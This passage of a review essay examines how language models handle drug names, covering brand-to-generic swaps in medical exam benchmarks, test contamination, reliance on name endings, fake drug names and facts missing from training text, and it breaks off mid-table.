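The models could usually match brand and generic drug names. Gallifant and colleagues tested this separately with multiple-choice questions that paired each brand name in RABBITS with its generic name and vice versa. The larger open models and the commercial models answered correctly more than 97% of the time. Gemini's scores are missing because Google's safety filters interfered.

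A score of 97% still leaves room for some plain ignorance. A MedMCQA question in RABBITS has about 1.8 replaced names. If a model fails to recognise each brand with an independent chance of 3%, the share of questions with at least one unknown brand is

1 − 0.97^1.8 ≈ 5%.

The model would still answer some questions correctly without knowing the name, so this can't account for the 11.5 points that Llama-3-70B lost on MedMCQA. It could account for some of the smaller losses.

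Danielle Bitterman, the study's senior author, described a more direct check in a lecture the following year. According to her slides (Bitterman 2025, *Welcome to Clinic*), scores still fell when the researchers supplied the brand and generic names along with the question. The slides don't give the size of that fall, so the extra information may have helped somewhat. But if a model gets the question wrong even when the prompt states that Zomig is zolmitriptan, the problem isn't just that it doesn't recognize the brand name.

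### How much of the drop could be chance

A score based on a few hundred questions is somewhat imprecise. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error, which measures how far the score would typically move with another sample of similar questions, is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For 70% accuracy on 348 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/348), or about 2.5 percentage points. If the generic and brand versions used separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.5 points, almost as large as the average drop.

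RABBITS asks the same questions twice, which changes the calculation. An unusually easy set of questions raises both scores, so its effect cancels out. Only questions on which the model's result changed affect the difference. If the swap turns b right answers into wrong ones and c wrong answers into right ones, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

On MedMCQA, Llama-3-70B had 40 fewer correct answers after the swap, a drop of 11.5 points. The standard error of that drop depends on how many answers changed in each direction. It is 1.7 points if the model lost 40 correct answers and gained none, 2.5 points if it lost 60 and gained 20, and 3.9 points in the most extreme case, where all 76 wrong answers became right and 116 right ones became wrong. The drop is therefore hard to explain by chance, however the changes were divided.

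Smaller drops are less certain. GPT-4o had 7 fewer correct answers on MedQA, a loss of 1.9 points. If it got 15 questions newly wrong and 8 newly right, the standard error would be 1.3 points, and a difference of this size could easily be chance. Gallifant and colleagues report only the total scores, so readers can't calculate the exact standard error from their tables. They also kept the full set of altered questions private to keep it out of training data.

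Twenty-one of the 23 models did worse, which is good evidence of a general effect. The evidence would be stronger if the results were independent, but the models all answered the same questions, and several came from the same developers. A swap that made a question misleading could lower all of their scores. The physicians' review makes such swaps less likely here than in Xian and colleagues' experiment.

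### Scores that look wrong

Some of the scores for commercial models are hard to believe. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 97.3% on average before the swap, 7 points more than GPT-4o, a newer and much stronger model. Xian and colleagues measured GPT-3.5's accuracy at only 43.8% on similar drug questions. Gemini 1.5 Flash also beat the more capable Gemini 1.5 Pro by almost 10 points. The paper doesn't discuss these results, which might come from an error in how a program read or scored the replies.

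Gemini 1 Pro is also unusual because it answered 20 more MedMCQA questions correctly after the swap. Google's safety filters are one possible explanation. If they blocked some exam questions, but fewer with brand names than with generic ones, the score would rise without any change in the model's knowledge. The paper reports only that the filters affected the name-matching test.

The abstract of the version that Gallifant and colleagues published in November 2024 omits these scores and still describes a consistent drop of 1 to 10%. This description doesn't quite match the detailed results in the June preprint, where two models improved on average and the largest losses on MedMCQA alone exceeded 12 points.

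Leaving out GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1 Pro increases the average loss from 3.9 to 4.6 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on them. The researchers' claim that commercial models are more robust is less certain. The other four commercial models lost about 3 points on average, compared with almost 6 for the open models with at least 7 billion parameters. But if the scoring went wrong for some commercial models, it may have gone wrong for others in less obvious ways.

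### Whether memorised exam questions explain the drop

Gallifant and colleagues propose contamination as a possible cause. A model that has seen a test question during training may remember its answer instead of working it out. Their argument depends on several claims:

1. Copies of the exam questions occur in the text that developers use for training.
2. The tested models trained on that text, or on similar text.
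3. They memorised answers to questions in their original wording.
4. A brand name disrupts this memory, so the model has to fall back on its medical knowledge.
5. The drop in accuracy therefore comes from answers that the model had memorised rather than understood.

To test whether the questions appear in training text, the researchers searched Dolma, a public collection of about 3 trillion tokens. They split each question into sequences of eight tokens and looked for exact matches. By this measure, 99.21% of MedQA's test questions and 34.13% of MedMCQA's overlapped with Dolma.

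An eight-token overlap is much less than a copy of a question with its answer. Many patient descriptions use stock phrases, such as "comes to the physician because of", which also appear in other practice questions. Longer questions also have more chances to match. At the average lengths given earlier, a MedQA question contains about 110 eight-token sequences and a MedMCQA question only five or six. The paper doesn't specify how many matches make a question contaminated. If one is enough and each sequence has an independent 4% chance of matching by coincidence, about 99% of MedQA questions would count as contaminated, but only about 20% of MedMCQA questions. Length alone could produce most of the gap between the two exams.

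The overlap was 99.21% for MedQA's test questions but 86.92% for its training questions. Length can't explain this difference, since the two groups should be similar in length and style. Complete copies of the test set on the web could have caused it, so some real contamination is likely, even if 99.21% overstates it.

Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge that none of the models they tested were trained specifically on the public collections they searched, including Dolma. They use those collections as a stand-in for the internet. This is reasonable, since most developers train on large amounts of web text, but it can't show what any one model memorised.

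Accuracy fell more than twice as much on MedMCQA as on MedQA, even though MedQA overlaps with Dolma almost three times as often. This also doesn't fit the simplest form of the argument. If brand names disrupt the memory of leaked questions, accuracy should fall most on the exam with the most leaks. The researchers suggest that heavy contamination protected MedQA, because a model may recognise a long, familiar case despite a changed drug name and still recall the answer.

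That could be true, but the theory is hard to test if contamination can cause a large drop on one exam and prevent it on another, because almost any result would fit. A simpler explanation is that MedMCQA questions are much shorter. In a long MedQA case, some of the swapped names may be medicines in the patient's history that have little to do with the answer. In a MedMCQA question that asks only about drug names, the swap can change nearly all the useful information. This would cause a larger drop whether or not the model had seen the question before.

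Gallifant and colleagues also tested OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters trained only on Dolma. Its accuracy on MedQA was 31.22% and did not drop after the swap. On MedMCQA, its accuracy fell from 40.90% to 37.93%. They present this as support for their explanation because accuracy changed in the same direction as in the other models.

The OLMo result is better evidence against their view. If nearly all of MedQA's test questions were in its training data and it had memorised the answers, it should have scored far above 31%. By the earlier formula for guessing, that score means it had the answers to about 8% of the questions and guessed the rest. It did better on MedMCQA, which had much less overlap with its training data. OLMo's results also can't show whether contamination protects a model from a drop, because it had few memorised answers to lose. Its fall on MedMCQA amounts to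 about ten questions, which could be chance.

Contamination may well have inflated some models' original scores, especially those of larger models, which tend to memorise more. But the evidence doesn't establish that it caused the drop. By her 2025 lecture, Bitterman listed contamination as one of three possible causes, phrased the link to MedQA as a question, and noted that recalling a fact is not the same as being able to use it.

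Gallifant and colleagues could test their explanation with data they already have. About two thirds of the MedMCQA questions showed no overlap with Dolma. If memorisation causes the drop, the drop should be smaller on those questions. A stronger test would use new questions that no model could have seen, each in a generic and a brand version. An equally large drop on these questions would show that brand names can cause errors even when a model hasn't memorised the question.

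### Rare names as another explanation

Brand names are much rarer than generic names in public training data. Gallifant and colleagues counted both in four large collections of text. The median, or middle value when the names are in order of frequency, was:

| Collection | Median count, generic names | Median count, brand names |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 136,682 | 698 |
| RedPajama | 42,549 | 84 |
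| The Pile | 28,074 | 19 |
| C4 | 5,454 | 26 |

In Dolma, the typical generic name occurs almost 200 times as often as the typical brand name. The averages are closer, at 564,151 occurrences for generic names and 234,138 for brand names, because a few very common brand names pull the brand average up. Some of those brand names may have everyday meanings that the researchers missed.

A model that has read "zolmitriptan" thousands of times has had many chances to learn what the drug treats and which drugs it interacts with. The model may have seen "Zomig" often enough to link the two names, but not often enough to learn the same facts under the brand name. To answer a question about Zomig, it would then have to recall the generic name, unprompted, and use what it knows about zolmitriptan. This fits the high matching scores, the lower exam scores, and the larger drop on MedMCQA, where the answers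 depend more on the names.

The frequency counts probably exaggerate how rare the tested brands were. The paper's description suggests that the counts cover the 4,297 brands left after everyday words were removed, not the 525 that a physician later picked. A physician choosing one brand for each drug would tend to choose a familiar one. The paper also doesn't report whether rarer brands caused larger drops, which would be the obvious way to test whether rarity explains the drops.

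Brand names can be harder for a model than generic names even when no test question has leaked. *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* (2026) provides some support for this from two specialised models that check the spelling of drug names. On a set of names from outside their training vocabulary, the odds of a correct prediction for a brand name were 0.53 times those for a generic name of the same length with one model, and 0.35 times with the other. On names from RxNorm, the difference was much smaller with the first model, and there was none with the second. But companies invent brand names, and an invented name may be difficult to spell-check however common it is.

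Bitterman's slides also report a follow-up study of cancer drugs, with a result that doesn't involve memorised questions. Models matched brand and generic names correctly 84% to 97% of the time. Even so, when the researchers scored how positive the associations with each name were, generic names scored higher than brand names in every model. A drug's two names seem to carry different associations even when a model can match them.

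Brand names differ from generic names in how often they appear in text, and they usually lack the ending that shows a drug's class. RABBITS changes both at once, so its results can't separate the effect of an unfamiliar name from the effect of losing that ending.

### Newer models and the names they use

All the models in RABBITS date from 2024 or earlier, so the average drop of 4 points describes only those older models. Gallifant and colleagues set up a public leaderboard for later models, but it doesn't appear to have results for any from 2025 or 2026, and nobody seems to have published a rerun elsewhere. Models that answer almost every exam question correctly might lose less, but this is untested.

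Later studies have used parts of the method for other purposes. *When helpfulness backfires* (2025) takes its drug names from RABBITS to test whether models refuse illogical medical requests, though it gives the number of pairs as 550 instead of 525. *ColdDDI* (2026) describes a swap for a language model trained to predict whether two drugs interact. It replaces both drug names with up to three recorded synonyms and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the model has learned about the drugs themselves, its prediction should hardly change, while a large drop in performance would suggest that it relies on the exact names. Trying several synonyms makes the result depend less on one odd choice than in RABBITS, which uses a single brand per drug.

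*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on which names current models use in their own answers. The researchers asked 41 models from eight developers for advice on 19 mental health cases. They wrote each case in three versions: as a clinician describing a patient, as a caregiver describing a loved one, and as a person describing themselves. They asked each model five questions about each version, three times each, and collected 35,055 answers. They then searched the answers for the generic names of three drugs and their best-known brand names.

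The table shows how often the brand name appeared, alone or next to the generic name, in answers that named the drug.

| Drug and brand | Clinician asks | Caregiver asks | Patient asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sertraline (Zoloft) | 17% | 29% | 35% |
| Aripiprazole (Abilify) | 13% | 31% | 37% |
| Lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse) | 67% | 85% | 85% |

A third of the mentions of lisdexamfetamine in answers to caregivers and patients gave only the brand name, Vyvanse. Someone who asks a follow-up question after reading such an answer will probably use that name too, so swaps like those in RABBITS can arise without anyone trying to confuse the model.

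The reason for the pattern is unclear. Flathers and colleagues consider two possible explanations: marketing material in the training data and a tendency for models to use more familiar words with non-experts. They warn that the effect is free advertising for one manufacturer in either case. The wording of the cases may also have contributed, because the clinician versions used clipped medical language and always named the diagnosis when there was one, while most of the others only described symptoms. The researchers also sent single questions directly to the models, without the extra instructions and web search that a consumer chatbot may have.

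These results show which names models choose, but not whether their advice changes with the name. In another part of the study, Flathers and colleagues asked 29 of the models to rate 139 medications for each case, but they listed the drugs by generic name. It is still unknown whether a model would rate Zoloft as highly as sertraline, and the researchers consider a comparison of this kind one of the most useful extensions of their work.

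## What models infer from the name itself

Replacing "zolmitriptan" with "Zomig" substitutes a rarer name and removes the ending "-triptan", which marks a group of migraine drugs. Either change could alter a model's answer. Researchers have separately studied what models infer from the parts of a name, which facts they have memorised about it, and how often the name or those facts appear in training text.

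### What a drug's ending gives away

An affix is a fixed part of a drug name, usually the ending, that signals the drug's class. For example, "-cillin" marks penicillin antibiotics. The World Health Organization standardises many affixes, so a pharmacist can often tell what kind of drug an unfamiliar name refers to. A model can reasonably make the same inference, but problems arise when it states the guess as fact or when two drugs share an ending but differ in a way that matters to the patient.

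Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, measured how much models rely on affixes. They took one drug for each of 653 affixes on a list from the American Medical Association. For ampicillin, they made up the fake drug "dimicillin", which keeps the real affix "-cillin" and replaces the rest of the name. They also made up the nonsense word "dimiglimto", which has the same invented beginning but replaces the affix too. The invented parts were about as long as the parts they replaced, and the researchers searched Google to check that none of the fake drugs existed.

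Dimicillin and dimiglimto differ only in their endings, so if a model treats the first as an antibiotic and rejects the second, the ending caused the difference. Comparing such pairs therefore gives causal evidence about affixes, at least for invented names.

The researchers gave the models two tasks. In the multiple-choice task, the models chose what the drug was from four options: the definition that fits the affix, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". In the open-ended task, they answered questions such as whether dimicillin is effective against bacterial infections. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judged whether each reply treated the drug as real. Its judgements matched human labels on 92.3% of 300 replies.

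The judge was told to count any discussion of the name in a medical context as treating the drug as real. Read strictly, that instruction covers even a careful reply explaining that "-cillin" usually marks a penicillin but that dimicillin doesn't seem to exist.

Mo and colleagues tested ten models. Three were commercial (Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini), four were general open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-7B and two 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3), and three were medical (MedGemma 1.5, HuatuoGPT-o1 and Meditron3). HuatuoGPT-o1 and Meditron3 are versions of Qwen2.5-7B with further medical training.

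Across the models, fake drug names with a real affix led to more answers that fitted the affix, or more replies that treated the drug as real, than nonsense words did. In the multiple-choice task, the effect was stronger in larger models such as Llama 3.1 70B and the Gemini models. This makes sense, because a model has to know what "-cillin" means before the ending can mislead it. In the open-ended task, HuatuoGPT-o1 and Meditron3 often treated even nonsense words as real medicines, so the affix made less difference.

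The open-ended questions named a disease, which gives some information about the drug, but this can't explain the difference between the two kinds of name because the nonsense words came with the same diseases. The effect also appeared when the researchers asked only "What is dimicillin?" and when they added affixes to everyday words to make names such as "tablecillin".

When asked to reason before answering, the models accepted fewer fake drugs but also rejected real ones slightly more often. Step-by-step reasoning might therefore reduce some errors in tests like Xian and colleagues', though choosing among four real drugs is a different task from spotting an invented one.

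A confident tone was no sign that a drug existed. When Gemini 3 Flash treated a fake drug as real, it expressed some uncertainty in only 1.8% of its replies, compared with 27.1% for the standard OLMo 3 model and 33.6% for Meditron3. All three expressed uncertainty more often about real drugs, at 5.0%, 28.3% and 41.9% respectively.

It is less clear how dependable the effect is for any single affix. Mo and colleagues attached each affix to ten invented name stems and tested the resulting names on two of the models. They called an affix stable if the model's average preference for the matching answer, minus one standard deviation, stayed above a fixed threshold. The paper's main text states that few affixes passed this test, while an appendix describes stable results as widespread. In both, the strongest cases include several kinds of cancer drug, such as PARP inhibitors, whose names end in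 "-parib".

### Separating the affix from the whole name

Invented names show what an affix can do by itself. To find out how much it contributes to answers about real drugs, Mo and colleagues compared four versions of each name. Let p_R be the model's probability for the expected answer with the real name, p_A the probability with only the affix kept, p_S with only the name stem kept, and p_N with neither. The expected answer is the right definition in the multiple-choice task and "Yes" in the open-ended one. The difference p_R − p_N is the total effect of the real name, and the three scores divide it up:

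affix score = (p_A − p_N) / (p_R − p_N)

stem score = (p_S − p_N) / (p_R − p_N)

whole-name score = (p_R − p_A − p_S + p_N) / (p_R − p_N)

The whole-name score is the share of the effect that appears only when the right name stem and the right affix occur together. Suppose the probabilities are 0.9 for the real name, 0.7 with only the affix, 0.3 with only the name stem and 0.2 with neither. The total effect is 0.7. The affix alone adds 0.5, so its score is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The name stem alone adds 0.1, so its score is about 0.14. The whole-name score is (0.9 − 0.7 − 0.3 + 0.2)/0.7, which is also about 0.14.

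The three scores add up to 1, apart from rounding, but a single score can be negative or greater than 1. In the open-ended task, antazoline, an antihistamine, had an affix score of 2.27 and a whole-name score of −1.52 with OLMo. The model was more likely to accept invented names with antazoline's ending than to accept antazoline itself.

The researchers made ten invented versions of each name and averaged the scores. They put a drug in the "no signal" group if its total effect was not reliably above 0.1. Otherwise, they put it in the group for the highest of its three scores, provided that score led the next by at least 0.1. The drug in the example would count as affix-dependent. This table shows how the 653 drugs divided among the groups in three models.

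| Model | Task | Affix | Whole name | Name stem | Mixed | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | Multiple choice | 120 | 115 | 11 | 23 | 384 |
| | Open-ended | 80 | 172 | 34 | 33 | 334 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Multiple choice | 206 | 157 | 9 | 31 | 250 |
| | Open-ended | 110 | 187 | 60 | 38 | 258 |
| Meditron3 | Multiple choice | 204 | 152 | 9 | 46 | 242 |
| | Open-ended | 39 | 97 | 23 | 20 | 474 |

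Mo and colleagues conclude that models often infer a drug name's meaning mainly from its affix. In the multiple-choice task, this holds for 18% to 32% of all the drugs, or about half of those that a model could reliably tell from nonsense. In the open-ended task, it holds for only 6% to 17% of all the drugs. The share is higher in the multiple-choice task, as expected, because the options were definitions of drug classes, which is the information an affix carries. Models probably take the same shortcut more often on exam questions that ask what a drug is for than on questions about a particular patient.

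Drugs fell into the "no signal" group for different reasons in different tests. In the multiple-choice task, OLMo and Qwen gave the right definition for only about a fifth to a quarter of these drugs, which suggests that the models hadn't learned them. In the open-ended task, 474 drugs fell into the group for Meditron3 because it answered "Yes" to almost everything, so real names could score only slightly higher than nonsense ones.

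A high affix score also doesn't prove that a model used the affix when it answered about the real drug. Suppose a model gives the right definition of ampicillin a probability of 0.95 when it sees the full name, and 0.90 when it sees only "-cillin". The affix score will be close to 1 whatever else the model has learned about ampicillin, because the full name adds only 0.05. The score shows that the affix would have been enough. Testing whether the model needed it would require blocking the affix's effect while leaving intact everything else the model has learned about the drug.

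### When the shortcut gives a wrong answer

The affix worked well for choosing a drug's class. Qwen's most probable option was correct for 92.8% of the affix-dependent drugs and 93.2% of the whole-name drugs. The errors appeared when a model had to write its own description of the drug.

When asked about antazoline for allergic eye inflammation, OLMo described a drug that narrows blood vessels. Naphazoline works that way, and the official ending "-azoline" covers both kinds of drug. When asked about seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug, OLMo gave the targets and trial results of other drugs whose names end in "-ciclib". Its descriptions of zolpidem and minocycline, which both had high whole-name scores, contained no facts from related drugs.

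Mo and colleagues also checked 70 replies that treated a fake drug as real. In 55 of them, some or all of the claims were true of a real drug, and the model often presented the fake name as another name for that drug. The other 15 contained only claims that the checkers could not trace to any drug.

The models' explanations rarely mentioned the affix. The researchers asked three models to explain their multiple-choice answers for 70 affix-dependent drugs, first with the real names and then with fake ones. With real names, Qwen mentioned the affix in 3 of the 51 cases where it chose the right definition, OLMo in 3 of 56, and Meditron3 in 1 of 65.

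With fake names, the affix was the only useful clue. Yet when the models chose the matching definition, Meditron3 mentioned the affix in only 2 of 42 cases and Qwen in 8 of 41. OLMo mentioned it more often, in 12 of 26 cases. OLMo was also the least likely of the three to accept the fake name, so it may have detected more often that it was guessing.

### Where the effect arises inside a model

To find where a model processes the affix, Mo and colleagues used activation patching. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token. Patching copies some of these numbers from one run of the model into another:

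1. Give the model a question about dimicillin and save the numbers from every layer.
2. Give it the same question about dimiglimto.
3. During the second run, replace the numbers for one token at one layer with those saved from the first run.
4. Measure how much the probability of the answer that fits the affix goes up.

Repeating this for every layer and token shows where the copied information changes the answer. The researchers did this for 168 sets of names covering 56 affixes. They chose only names that the tokenizer split into the same number of tokens, so that each token had a counterpart in the other run.

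In OLMo, which has 32 layers, copying had a strong effect at the last token of the drug name in roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the last token of the whole prompt in later layers, just before the model produces its answer. This suggests that the model combines the affix with the rest of the name early on and later passes the result to the end of the prompt. Copying the real name stem instead of the real affix had much less effect. Qwen showed the same pattern. In Meditron3, the effect at the end of the drug name was greatest in layer 4, where copying raised the probability by about 18 percentage points.

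For affix-dependent drugs, copying from a run with the affix alone had almost as much effect as copying from a run with the full real name. For whole-name drugs, copying from the full-name run had a larger effect. The scores had already separated the drugs this way, so this result is partly a consistency check, but it shows that the difference exists inside the model as well as in its output.

The researchers then trained a method to find a single direction in OLMo's internal numbers that controls whether it accepts a fake drug. Pushing the numbers in layer 8 along this direction changed 84% of strong acceptances into rejections, and pushing them the opposite way changed 76% of strong rejections into acceptances. Pushing them in a random direction had almost no effect.

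These experiments also provide causal evidence, because the researchers changed the model's internal state and watched the answer change. But they cover only models with about 7 billion parameters, and the method requires access to internal numbers that companies like Google and OpenAI don't release for their commercial models. Mo and colleagues also tested only drug names, although many disease names have meaningful parts too, such as "-itis" for inflammation.

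### Invented names without a drug ending

Models can accept a name as a drug even when it has no pharmaceutical affix. *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models can spot fabricated medications. According to Mo and colleagues, the models mistook the names of Pokémon, characters from a video game series, for real drugs when they appeared in medication lists. Some Pokémon names sound like medicines, but their creators weren't following the official naming system. The list probably contributes to the mistake, since every other item on it is a drug.

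Omar and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness with other invented medical details. They tested six models on 300 simulated patient cases that contained fabricated diseases, laboratory values or clinical signs (Medical Economics, 2025). Without safeguards, the models repeated or elaborated on the false details in up to 83% of cases. A warning in the prompt lowered the rate, but not to zero.

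In both tests, the prompt presented something false as true. A model may accept it because of what it infers from the name, or simply because the prompt states it. To tell which, researchers would need to compare different invented names in the same surrounding text, as Mo and colleagues did with dimicillin and dimiglimto.

The same difficulty affects invented names in exam questions. If "Brenduvic" replaces naproxen in the question about the patient with ulcers, the three real painkillers listed with it suggest that it is one too. A model could choose it for that reason, without inferring anything from its spelling.

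Models differ greatly in how easily they accept invented names. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models received 200 made-up names of microbes and could answer that the species was unknown. Across all models, 33.6% of answers treated the species as real. The rate was 92% for the small model Llama 3.2 3B, 4% for Grok 4, 2.5% for GPT-5 and 0.5% for GPT-5-nano. The best recent models can therefore reject nearly all invented names when the prompt offers "unknown" as an answer, but a doctor's note that lists an invented drug as a current medication offers no such option.

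### Chinese medicines with misleading names

Names of traditional Chinese medicines can be poor guides to their ingredients. For example, Xin Xue Pian, or "New Snow Tablets", contain no snow. Li, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, asked eight models for the ingredients of 220 medicines from China's official pharmacopoeia. All eight, including five with extra training in Chinese medicine, got most of the medicines wrong.

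Some answers seemed to come straight from the medicine's name. A version of BianCang, a model for Chinese medicine, listed saiga horn as the only ingredient of Saiga Horn Capsules, which have ten ingredients. For Compound Danshen Tablets, GPT-3.5 named only danshen, a kind of sage root, while other models added common herbs. Both medicines do contain the ingredient they are named after, so the name was a useful but incomplete clue.

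Li and colleagues conclude that models rely mainly on names to identify ingredients. Their evidence is weaker than Mo and colleagues' evidence on affixes because they give examples of literal readings without counting them and did not test whether changing a name changed the answer. A direct test would ask about an invented medicine with "saiga horn" in its name, then about the same medicine with a neutral name.

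Another kind of error has little to do with names. Licorice is an ingredient of 55 of the 220 medicines, but one version of BianCang listed it for 153. The model seems to have listed common ingredients when it hadn't learned the recipe. This frequency effect would occur whatever the medicine was called.

In a second test, the models had to determine whether a list of ingredients matched a medicine. Half the lists were correct, and in the others, the researchers had replaced half the ingredients. Four of the eight models answered "Yes" every time, which gave them a score of 50%. The best model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, scored 70.9%. One of the four improved to 82.3% when it received relevant pages from the pharmacopoeia, though its scores imply that it still accepted 39 of the 110 false lists. Results like these reflect the models' answering habits and missing knowledge more than how they read names.

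### Memorised facts that override the text

A name can also lead a model to recall a fact from training that conflicts with the text it is given. Longpre and colleagues (2021) tested this by replacing the answer in a passage and leaving the question unchanged. Suppose a passage explains that vitamin C prevents scurvy, and a tester changes "vitamin C" to "vitamin K" throughout. If the model is asked which vitamin prevents scurvy according to the passage, the correct answer is vitamin K, but a model that relies on memory will answer vitamin C.

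They summarised the results with a memorisation ratio. If p_o is the share of questions for which the model gives the original answer and p_s the share for which it gives the substitute, the ratio is

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s).

If a model gives the original answer to 20 questions out of 100, the substitute to 60 and something else to 20, M is 20/80, or 25%. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither name, so a model that gave 10 original answers, 10 substitutes and 80 other answers would have a ratio of 50%, although its main problem would be confusion rather than memory.

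Larger versions of the same model gave the memorised answer more often, as did models trained on automatically retrieved passages, which sometimes lack the answer. The second finding fits Yan and colleagues' suspicion that models trained on TriviaQA learn to rely less on the passage. The evidence is causal in one respect. Because the altered passage no longer contains the original answer, a model that still gives it must be drawing on something it learned earlier.

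Newer models, such as those Tighidet and colleagues tested, seem to do this less, but the comparison is uncertain because their test also renamed the subject of each article. A question about an invented person doesn't bring up a memorised answer the way a question about scurvy does. A fair comparison would repeat Longpre and colleagues' test on current models, with the original name still in the question.

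Xinnaojian Tablets contain only tea leaves, but in an example from Li and colleagues, HuatuoGPT2-7B, a model from 2023, listed ten other ingredients. When the researchers then asked whether the tablets were made of tea leaves, the model answered no and repeated the same ten. The second answer could have come from training or from the model's own first answer, so the example isn't clear evidence that the model had memorised the wrong ingredients.

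Exam questions use memorised facts differently, because they test whether a model knows them. The case of the woman on phenelzine, for example, doesn't state what phenelzine does. When a swapped distractor changes the answer, the cause is therefore more likely to be weak or missing knowledge of one of the drugs than a conflict between memory and text, unless the model had memorised the answer to the exam question itself, which is the contamination problem that Gallifant and colleagues raised.

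### How often training text contains a name or a fact

Gallifant and colleagues tested brand names and Xian and colleagues tested obscure distractors, but neither study showed that rarity caused the errors. Mo and colleagues came closer by counting how often each of 653 drug names occurs in OLMo's training text. Of these names, 37 never occurred and 28 occurred at least a million times.

Drugs with more common names tended to have higher whole-name scores, with rank correlations of 0.17 in the multiple-choice task and 0.19 in the open-ended one. In the multiple-choice task, they also tended to have lower affix scores, with a correlation of −0.21. This fits the idea that a model learns common drugs individually and relies on the affix for rare ones. The correlations are weak, though, and they aren't independent, because the three scores add up to 1 and a higher whole-name score therefore requires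 a lower score elsewhere.

Models may also struggle with rare names because tokenizers break them into fragments that don't match their meaningful parts. Mo and colleagues compared each drug's actual tokens with an ideal split between stem and affix, and found no significant link between how closely the two matched and the affix score.

How often a name occurs also differs from how often the text states a particular fact about it. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) measured this difference. An article may mention the antibiotic ciprofloxacin many times and give its indications, the diseases it treats, without giving its contraindications, the conditions that make it dangerous. One contraindication is myasthenia gravis, because ciprofloxacin can worsen the muscle weakness of people with this disease.

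Researchers took 574 drugs from PrimeKG, a medical database, with three diseases listed as indications and three as contraindications for each. They searched each drug's Wikipedia article and 40 research paper abstracts for these diseases. Together, the two sources mentioned 29.0% of the indications but only 15.9% of the contraindications.

The researchers express the gap as an odds ratio. The odds that the text names an indication are 0.290/0.710, or about 0.41, and the odds for a contraindication are 0.159/0.841, or about 0.19, which gives a ratio of roughly 2.2. The researchers compared each drug's indications only with its own contraindications and got 2.19, so famous drugs with long articles can't create the gap. FDA-required labels showed almost no gap, with an odds ratio of 1.05.

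Rayeed and colleagues then tested five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on 600 indications and 600 contraindications. Each question had five options, so guessing would score 20%. Accuracy on indications rose from 31.5% for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 49.8% for the largest (14 billion), but no model exceeded 27.2% on contraindications.

They suggest that models know fewer contraindications because ordinary text contains fewer of them, but they describe the link as a correlation. They did not have Qwen's training text, so they used Wikipedia and research abstracts instead.

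Their own figures suggest that the number of facts named on Wikipedia explains little of the gap. Wikipedia named 101 of the 600 indications and 40 of the 600 contraindications. On those facts, the largest model scored 84.2% for indications and 40.0% for contraindications. If Wikipedia had named 101 contraindications and the model had still got 40.0% of those right, its total contraindication score would have risen only from 27.2% to about 28.6%, and the gap would have stayed above 20 points.

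Counting a fact only as named or not named is crude because it ignores how often the fact appears. Text may repeat a drug's main use hundreds of times but mention a contraindication once in a long list. Contraindication questions may also be harder for other reasons. PrimeKG often records a narrow form of a disease, such as adult-onset myasthenia gravis, while the drug's label names only the broader disease. Even FDA labels named only 22.9% of the contraindications that the researchers looked for.

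Other evidence supports a causal role for written facts. When Rayeed and colleagues gave three models a passage that named the right disease, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 points on indications. However, this shows the effect of text in the prompt rather than text seen during training. The best evidence on training comes from earlier work on general knowledge, which Rayeed and colleagues cite. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that models answered trivia questions better when more training documents contained the relevant facts. When they retrained a model without some of those documents, it did worse on the questions that had depended on them. None of these studies of drug names includes a comparable retraining experiment.

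Affixes may also account for part of the gap. A model can infer from the ending "-cillin" that a drug treats bacterial infections, even if it has never read about that drug. Few endings indicate as much about who should avoid a drug. A model could therefore answer many questions about indications from the name alone, but questions about contraindications would more often require a fact about the specific drug. Repeating Rayeed and colleagues' test with brand names, which usually lack these endings, would help show how much the affixes contribute, as long as the brand and generic names were about equally common.

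## What a changed answer shows about the model

When a swapped name turns a right answer into a wrong one, it is tempting to conclude that the model knew the answer only under the old name. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The right answer did not change.
2. The model knew the answer before the swap.
3. The swap changed nothing but the name.
4. So the model's knowledge depends on the name.

Any of the three premises could be false. Even if all three are true, the conclusion could mean either that the model never learned the relevant fact under the new name or that it learned the fact but failed to use it.

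### Five tests with other kinds of edit

Checking the premises requires knowing how often answers change when the edit has little to do with names. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the right option with "None of the other answers". *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) puts each question into seven formats. *MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024) uses one language model to add misleading details about a patient to fool another. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) introduces an automatic attacker that picks from six kinds of edit. *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) introduces new exam questions about a fictional organ, the Glianorex.

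| Study | Material and edit | Models | Why it doesn't isolate names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues | 68 MedQA questions, right option removed | 6, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o | The removed option need not be a name (in the printed example it is "Reassurance") |
| Cocchieri and colleagues | 3,154 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU, a general exam collection; new order, labels or task | 11, including GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.3-70B | Most formats leave every name alone |
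| Ness and colleagues | 1,181 MedQA questions, patient details added in up to five attempts | 7, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The attacker adds whole sentences |
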